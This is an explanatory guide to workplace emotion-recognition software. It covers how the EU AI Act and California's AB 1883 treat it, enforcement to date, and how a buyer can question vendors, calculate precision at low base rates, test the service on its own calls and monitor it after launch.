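In Dublin, the Commission's guidelines put this outside the ban because the software uses only the words. The company would still have to follow data protection law. The AI Act also treats software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, whether or not it scores emotions, so the duties postponed to December 2027 would probably apply. If an update added typing speed to the anger score, the software would be using biometric data and the ban would apply immediately.

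Under AB 1883, the same email scores would become illegal in Sacramento on January 1, 2027, because the software collects employees' communications and infers anger from them. Scores for sentiment or tone are harder to classify. "Your parcel is lost" is negative but doesn't show that the agent is upset, and "impolite" describes a manner rather than an emotion. The bill doesn't define "emotional state", so a company that switched from anger scores to politeness scores would be taking a legal risk.

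The company then applies the software to the agents' voices. Both laws now prohibit the performance scores. If it used the results only for private coaching, the EU guidelines might allow it, but the California law has no exception for training. Here is how the two laws treat these and some other uses:

| Use | EU ban, as the Commission reads it | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring an agent's emails for anger | Not covered | Prohibited |
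| Scoring an agent's voice for anger | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Private coaching based on an agent's voice | Allowed if it can't affect the job | No exception |
| Scoring an applicant's voice | Prohibited | Not covered |
| Scoring a student's face for interest | Prohibited | Not covered |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue | Not covered | Probably not covered |

Scoring only the customer's side of a call falls outside the EU ban. It is probably legal in California too, since AB 1883 concerns tools used "on employees". But AB 1883 refers to "an individual's" emotional state, not an employee's, so a tool that records both people but scores only the customer might lead to a dispute.

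### The UK regulator and enforcement so far

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warned organisations about emotion analysis in October 2022. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said the ICO had not yet seen any emotion AI that satisfied data protection requirements (Slaughter and May, *ICO warns immature biometric technologies could discriminate*). He called the technology harmless as entertainment but promised close attention to anyone who used it for "important decisions about people" (Biometric Update, *UK regulator warns firms off AI emotional analysis*).

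The ICO still holds that view. Its current strategy, *Where we will focus*, calls emotion recognition in recruitment "speculative" and the science behind it "highly contested". Its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) lists work on automated hiring decisions and police facial recognition but no project on emotion recognition. The ICO's *What we have achieved so far on AI and biometrics* names two biometric enforcement cases, against Clearview AI and Serco Leisure, and both concerned facial recognition. The ICO does not appear to have fined anyone for scoring emotions.

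The clearest enforcement case predates the AI Act. In February 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached several GDPR principles by analysing customers' and employees' emotions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority fined the bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. It treated the recordings as ordinary personal data rather than specially protected biometric data. Data protection law can therefore restrict emotion scores even where the AI Act's ban doesn't apply, as with the bank's customers.

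No fine under the AI Act's ban seems to have become public by late 2026, and vendors may not be taking the ban seriously. Scott (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Shock* that, more than a year after it took effect, vendors were still pitching "agent wellbeing" dashboards that infer call-centre agents' emotions from their voices. Contract terms such as AWS's, which forbid uses that break the Act, don't show that customers comply.

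### The case for safety and coaching

Employers argue that detailed monitoring can improve safety and help them reward good work. Their argument is strongest for jobs in which a lapse can kill someone. Wolters Kluwer describes a headband that estimates fatigue from brain waves and alerts the wearer to danger, and says such devices could help employers meet their legal duty to protect staff. But the AI Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so this example is a poor argument against the EU ban. In California, an employer using the headband would have to consider AB 1883's separate rule on nervous-system data.

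Hume suggests using its scores in coaching to find the moment when a sales call changes tone. This could save a trainer from listening to hours of recordings, and a false alarm does little harm if the trainer just listens and moves on. The trainer could often find the same moment by scoring the customer's voice instead of the employee's.

Some employers' groups objected to AB 1883. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) complained that it severely restrained safety and management tools, such as those that monitor productivity or worksite access. The enacted law restricts those tools only if they use AI to infer emotions or collect data from the nervous system, so it doesn't restrict ordinary door-entry systems.

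### How monitored workers respond

Few studies examine workers whose employers score their emotions, and much of the evidence concerns attitudes or other kinds of monitoring. In a 2023 survey of US adults led by Shanley Corvite at the University of Michigan, about a third expected no benefit to themselves from emotion AI at work. Many worried about privacy and about employers trusting incorrect scores. Partnership on AI cites American and British surveys in which almost everyone found some current uses in hiring and advertising unacceptable. The high opt-in rate for the British badges suggests more acceptance, but those workers had volunteered for a trial and may have found it awkward to refuse.

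Monitoring may also cause some of the stress that employers hope to detect. The Commission's guidelines cite research suggesting that continuous monitoring with wearable devices can increase stress at work and affect productivity.

Workers can also change their behaviour to suit the software. The Real Life essay *Recorded for quality assurance* describes call-centre employees adjusting how they speak in response to a system whose judgements they can't predict. If a bonus depended on a joy score, agents would have a reason to sound cheerful whatever they felt, so the score would become a worse guide to their feelings. Agents whose accents or faces the software misreads would have to work harder for the same score.

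Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring at Syracuse University, told The Irish Times that employees are less likely to resist the technology if they help decide how their employer uses it. He thinks cameras that track expressions could be useful if employers don't use them for "negative feedback". This condition would rule out the performance reviews in the Dublin and Sacramento example.

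## What should a buyer ask and test before relying on the scores?

A buyer should first ask whether the decision depends on emotion, then question the vendor, and then test the service on the company's own recordings or messages. The test matters most because, when few callers are angry, a service that finds 80% of them can still be wrong in six out of seven alerts. Such a service can help a supervisor choose which calls to listen to, but it is a poor basis for a decision about one person.

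### Does the decision depend on emotion?

Companies often use emotion as a stand-in for something they could measure directly. A call centre that wants to keep its customers can check who called again about the same problem and who cancelled. An advertiser can compare sales in towns where it ran different advertisements. A manager who worries that a team is overworked can look at the team's hours or run an anonymous survey.

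The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) tells organisations to consider alternatives that don't use AI, and to initially decide whether to go ahead once they understand the purpose and setting. A buyer could reject an emotion service at that point without testing it. NIST is now revising the framework. According to its *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects, so its advice on comparing groups may change.

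The best argument for emotion scores is that they are fast and cover everyone. If only 5% of customers answer a survey, the survey misses the other 95%, who may feel differently. A score can also arrive during a call, while a supervisor can still step in, whereas a cancellation may come weeks later.

Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, suggests also asking who benefits and whether the system gives more power to people who already have a lot. A caller may benefit if an anger score brings a quicker apology, but loses out if the company uses a sadness score to time a sales pitch. Mohammad lists advertising to people when they are emotionally vulnerable as a misuse of the technology.

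### Eight questions for the vendor

Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues observe in *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* that tools once used by specialists are now used by people who often don't know the tools' limits. A buyer without a specialist on staff can still ask these questions and insist on written answers.

1. What does the score stand for? A good answer explains whose judgement the model predicts, such as that of strangers who heard the clip without context, and whether 0.7 is a probability, an intensity or something else. The answer also has to fit the purpose. Mohammad notes that users often assume an off-the-shelf system does the task they have in mind. A model that scores how emotional the wording is may work for reviews of kettles but not of novels, where much of the emotion belongs to the plot. Stop if the vendor claims to detect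 what people really feel.

2. Who set the reference labels? The vendor should know how many raters judged each item, where they came from, which languages they spoke, what instructions they had and how often they agreed. Ask for the individual ratings too, because a majority vote can hide a group of raters who consistently heard something else. Stop if the vendor can't describe the raters. Give the results little weight if the raters saw the software's verdict before giving their own, as in the hiring test by Bombardelli and colleagues.

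3. Which version did the vendor test, and on what? Look for the version now on sale, the names of the test collections, and a statement on whether any test speakers also appear in the training data. Few vendors will have results for material just like the buyer's, so that gap alone needn't end the discussion. It should if the vendor also refuses a trial.

4. How do the results differ by emotion, language and group? The vendor should supply recall and the false-alarm rate for each, with the number of cases. A recall of 80% measured on 20 recordings has a margin of error of about 18 points. If the scores will affect individuals, one overall accuracy figure isn't enough, and the buyer should stop unless it can make the comparisons itself.

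5. Are the scores calibrated, and at what base rate? Hume AI describes every score in its current service as a probability, so a customer can reasonably ask on what material that holds. Suppose a vendor calibrated its scores on recordings of which half were angry. In a call centre where 2% of calls are angry, a score of 0.8 would then mean a chance of about 8%, even if the angry and calm calls sounded just like those in the test. A good answer includes a table of scores and observed frequencies, together with the base rate. Stop if a business rule depends on the scores being probabilities and the vendor can neither provide such a table nor let the buyer make one.

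6. How much notice will customers get before the model changes? Updates have changed the answers of several commercial services. The contract should therefore provide for a separate model version number, written notice, and a period in which both versions run so that the buyer can repeat its test. If the vendor can replace the model without notice, don't build a fixed cut-off around it.

7. What happens to the recordings and the scores? The vendor should specify how long it keeps them, which subcontractors receive them, whether it trains models on them and how a customer can have them deleted. Bombardelli and colleagues analysed unredacted audio but say that they keep only de-identified material, such as measurements and redacted transcripts, in the long term. Stop if the vendor can't give a retention period, or insists on training its models on calls when the callers haven't agreed to it.

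8. Does the contract permit this use? MorphCast, for example, bars customers from using its services to infer the emotions of employees, contractors or job candidates at work. Stop if the written terms exclude the planned use, even if a salesperson says it is fine. Permission from the vendor doesn't make a use legal either, since the EU's workplace ban also applies to employers.

The rules for a single product can be spread over several documents. Hume AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) bind anyone who accesses or uses the service, so a buyer should read them before sending the first test recording. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) adds a list of prohibited uses, and its *Use case guidelines* require commercial applications to follow The Hume Initiative's ethical guidelines. The Initiative expects the recommendations in its *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* to "evolve and grow", so a use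 that is acceptable when a customer signs might not be a year later.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a call centre handles 10,000 calls a month and 2% of the callers are angry. Its service has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 10% of the other calls.

The service flags 160 of the 200 angry callers and 980 of the 9,800 others. Its precision is 160 ÷ (160 + 980), or 14%.

A sales demonstration could make the same service look much better. With 100 angry calls and 100 calm ones, it would flag 80 of the angry calls and 10 of the calm ones, for a precision of 89%. Its error rates are the same in both cases, and only the mix of calls has changed:

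precision = b × r ÷ [ b × r + (1 − b) × f ]

Here b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. The table applies the formula to 10,000 calls with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

| Base rate | Angry calls found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |

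A base rate of 2% isn't unusually low, since the figure for clear negative emotion in SoundHound's random sample of calls was under 1%.

At a 2% base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6% for half the alerts to be correct. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. If a higher cut-off cut the false-alarm rate to 2% and recall to 50%, precision would rise to 34%, but the service would miss 100 of the 200 angry callers.

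A service with 14% precision is wrong about most of the callers it flags, but it can still save time by helping a supervisor choose which calls to check. If each call takes five minutes to check, a supervisor who checks only flagged calls will find an angry caller about every 36 minutes. One who picks calls at random will need more than four hours to find one.

### A test on the company's own calls

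In *Measure*, part of the practical suggestions that accompany the framework, NIST describes current AI systems as brittle and expects organisations to need local evaluations. Hume AI's guidelines point out that anger on a football field sounds different from anger on a customer service call, which is a good reason to test locally. Debaupte and colleagues also advise companies to evaluate models on their own mix of traffic.

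Here are the steps for a call centre. The same steps work for emails or video.

1. Write down the pass mark before seeing any results. It might be to find at least 70% of angry calls with no more than 400 alerts per 10,000 calls. A team that sets the standard afterwards may choose one that the service happens to meet.

2. Sample the company's own recent calls. Include every site, shift and language, and keep the bad phone lines. If the service returns no score for an angry call, count that as a miss.

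3. Have at least three people label each call without seeing the service's scores or each other's answers. Give them the whole call and a written definition of "angry", and choose people who know the callers' language and dialect.

4. Measure how often the raters agree, using kappa or a similar measure. If agreement is low, rewrite the definition and try again. If it stays low, stop, because there would be no reliable labels to test the service against.

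5. Run one fixed version of the service on every call. Record the version, date and settings, and the exact prompt if it is a general AI model. Send some calls twice to see whether the scores stay the same.

6. Split the calls into two halves, keeping all of a caller's calls in the same half. Use the first half to choose the cut-off, then apply it once to the second half and report only those results. A cut-off suits the calls used to choose it, so it would look better on them than on new ones.

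7. Compare recall and false-alarm rates between languages, accents and groups of people. Mohammad warns against guessing people's race or gender from their names or language, so it is better to ask volunteers to describe themselves.

8. Compare the service with a simple rule, such as flagging calls that contain "cancel" or "complaint", or callers who have rung three times in a week. Let both flag the same number of calls and count the angry ones.

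Using several raters matters most when the emotion is rare. Suppose a single rater recognises all 200 angry calls in 10,000 but also labels 2% of the calm ones "angry". That adds 196 mistakes, so almost half the calls labelled "angry" are wrong. Measured against those labels, a perfect service would find only the 200 angry calls and appear to have a recall of 51%. If three raters each make such mistakes independently, a majority vote cuts the 196 mistakes to about 12. The vote helps much less if all three raters misunderstand the same accent.

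Comparing the service with the simple rule in step 8 shows whether the service is worth its price. If the rule finds 110 angry calls and the service finds 115, the company has little reason to send its recordings to an outside vendor. But if the two find different calls, using both could be worthwhile.

Because Hume's current service withholds scores below its own cut-off, a tester can't tell whether a lower one would have caught more angry calls.

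### How many calls does the test need?

The precision of the recall estimate depends on the number of angry calls, not the total number of calls. A standard formula gives the number needed for a chosen margin of error:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected recall, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a recall of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246 angry calls. If 2% of calls are angry, a random sample would need about 12,300 calls to include 246 angry ones.

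Those 12,300 calls cover only the final test. The part of the sample used to choose the cut-off can be smaller, but it needs its own angry calls. A company that accepts a margin of ten points needs about 62 angry calls, or 3,100 calls in total, for the final test.

The false-alarm rate needs a tighter margin of error because calm calls are so common. If the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, precision could range from 25% down to 10%. Measuring a rate of 10% to within one percentage point takes about 3,460 calm calls, which a random sample of 12,300 calls easily provides.

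Training a custom model takes far fewer examples than testing it. Hume AI used to tell customers that they generally needed at least ten samples per class to train a useful one. If a buyer tested a model on only ten angry calls, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

Enriched sampling can reduce the amount of labelling needed. The tester labels a larger share of the calls likely to include anger, such as those that led to a complaint or a transfer to a supervisor, and a random sample of the other calls. The tester then weights the results by each group's share of all calls.

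Suppose a company has 100,000 calls, of which 5,000 led to a complaint or a transfer. The tester labels 800 of these and 3,800 of the rest:

| | Complaint or transfer | All other calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the period | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Calls labelled | 800 | 3,800 |
| Angry calls among them | 240 | 20 |
| Angry calls the service found | 216 (90%) | 10 (50%) |
| Calls that each labelled call represents | 6.25 | 25 |

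Without weights, the service's recall appears to be 226 out of 260, or 87%. With weights, the 240 angry calls in the first group represent 1,500 angry calls, and the 20 in the second represent 500. The service would find 1,350 of the first group and 250 of the second, so its recall is 1,600 ÷ 2,000, or 80%. The unweighted figure is too high because complaint calls contain more obvious anger.

The margin of error here is about seven points. A random sample would need roughly 6,300 labelled calls to match it, so the enriched sample of 4,600 saves about a quarter of the labelling. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 angry calls in the second column, and labelling more complaint calls would hardly reduce it.

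The tester shouldn't choose which calls to label only by the service's own scores. If nobody labels the calls with low anger scores, the test will miss any angry callers among them.

Comparing groups takes more labels. If the 246 angry calls are spread evenly over four groups, each group's recall has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test could miss a sizeable gap between two groups. A company can draw a separate enriched sample for a small group, or acknowledge that it doesn't know how well the service works for those people.

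### Which uses can tolerate these errors?

Tracking trends over many messages carries the least risk, since one wrong score barely affects the total. But errors in the same direction don't cancel out. In the call-centre example, the service flags 11.4% of calls when 2% of callers are angry. If anger doubles to 4%, the service flags 12.8%, so a large change looks small. An update that raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 11.4% would produce the same 12.8% with no change in the share of angry callers.

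A company that knows the error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the month with more anger, this gives (12.8 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10), or 4%. The correction works only while the error rates stay the same.

Checking a trend with a second method also helps. *Robust to Which Measure* describes a study of 351,734 narratives in which the conclusions did not entirely hold when the measure of emotion changed. Mohammad recommends letting users of a chart open the messages behind it. A manager might then discover that a rise in "sadness" comes from customers apologising for late payments.

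Alerts that prompt human review carry more risk, because a false alarm wastes the reviewer's time and may affect how they treat someone. They are a reasonable use of the scores if the reviewer listens to the call and no action follows from the alert alone. A company could test whether the alerts help by giving them to a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing repeat calls and complaints between the two groups.

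Decisions about one person carry the most risk. Mohammad advises against using emotion recognition for fully automated decisions and recommends treating it as one source of information among many. He adds that these systems often have little relevant information about the individual and rely instead on patterns from groups. Debaupte and colleagues conclude that no action should be controlled by emotion scores alone.

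Collecting more scores about the same person doesn't solve this. Suppose a service wrongly labels 10% of most agents' calm calls as angry, but 30% of one agent's because of her accent. After 1,000 calm calls, she has 300 false flags and a typical colleague has 100. The large number of calls makes the difference look reliable, although it reflects the software's errors and not her temper.

A company shouldn't use the scores at all for pay, hiring or discipline when it can examine the person's work directly. The software can't ask an agent what happened, as a manager can, and a biased model can affect a whole company rather than one manager's team. Managers misjudge people too, and a service at least applies the same model to everyone, so there is a fair argument for testing managers and software against the same blind labels.

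### Reviewers, appeals and monitoring

A human reviewer protects people only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the service. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, can prevent this, as it seems to have done in Rhue's follow-up study.

At the 14% precision measured in the test, a careful reviewer should reject about 86% of the alerts. If reviewers confirm half of them, either the calls have changed or the reviewers are deferring to the score. To find out which, the company can mix flagged and unflagged calls, hide the scores, and see whether reviewers still confirm as many of the flagged calls.

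Reviewers should also write down their own judgement before they see the score. They may also come to trust the alerts too little. If they reject six alerts in seven, they may stop listening carefully and dismiss the seventh, so a company may prefer fewer alerts even if the service then misses more angry callers.

#### Appeals and records

People can't appeal against a score they don't know about, so the company has to tell them that it uses the service and what the scores affect. NIST recommends that organisations give people a way to report problems and appeal, and include the results when they evaluate the system. The person who decides the appeal should listen to the recording without seeing the score, hear the other side's account and have the power to reverse the decision. There may be many errors even if there are few appeals, because many people won't bother to appeal or will be afraid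 to.

Mohammad cites an argument that being able to challenge a prediction matters more than having it explained. If a call-centre agent is told that her voice scored 0.82 for anger because of its pitch, she can do little with that explanation. With the recording and the exact time of the alert, she can show that she was speaking over a noisy line.

An appeal also needs records. Bombardelli and colleagues log every request with the model version, prompt and measurements used. A buyer should add the score, the cut-off, the reviewer's decision and the result of any appeal. These records are sensitive, so they need restricted access and a deletion date.

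#### Monitoring and switching off

After launch, the company should keep labelling a random sample of calls, because checking only flagged calls would measure precision but not how many angry callers the service misses. In the example, only 40 of the 8,860 unflagged calls are from angry callers, so a monthly sample of 500 unflagged calls would contain about two, and estimating recall would take many months. Meanwhile, the company can check whether the service flagged calls that later led to complaints, although the anger in those calls is probably more obvious.

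A buyer can also easily track the share of calls flagged and the share that return no score. With 10,000 calls a month, random variation alone would usually leave the flagged share between about 10.8% and 12.0%. A value outside that range could be due to a model update, a new telephone system or a billing mistake that has really made customers angry. Labelling a fresh sample of calls would help identify the cause.

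NIST also recommends that organisations have a way to switch off a system that performs badly, and decide in advance who is responsible. The company could name a manager who must turn off the alerts if, for example, precision stays below 10% for two months in a row. Staff need to be able to handle calls without the scores in any case, because the vendor may close the service, as IBM and Hume AI have done.
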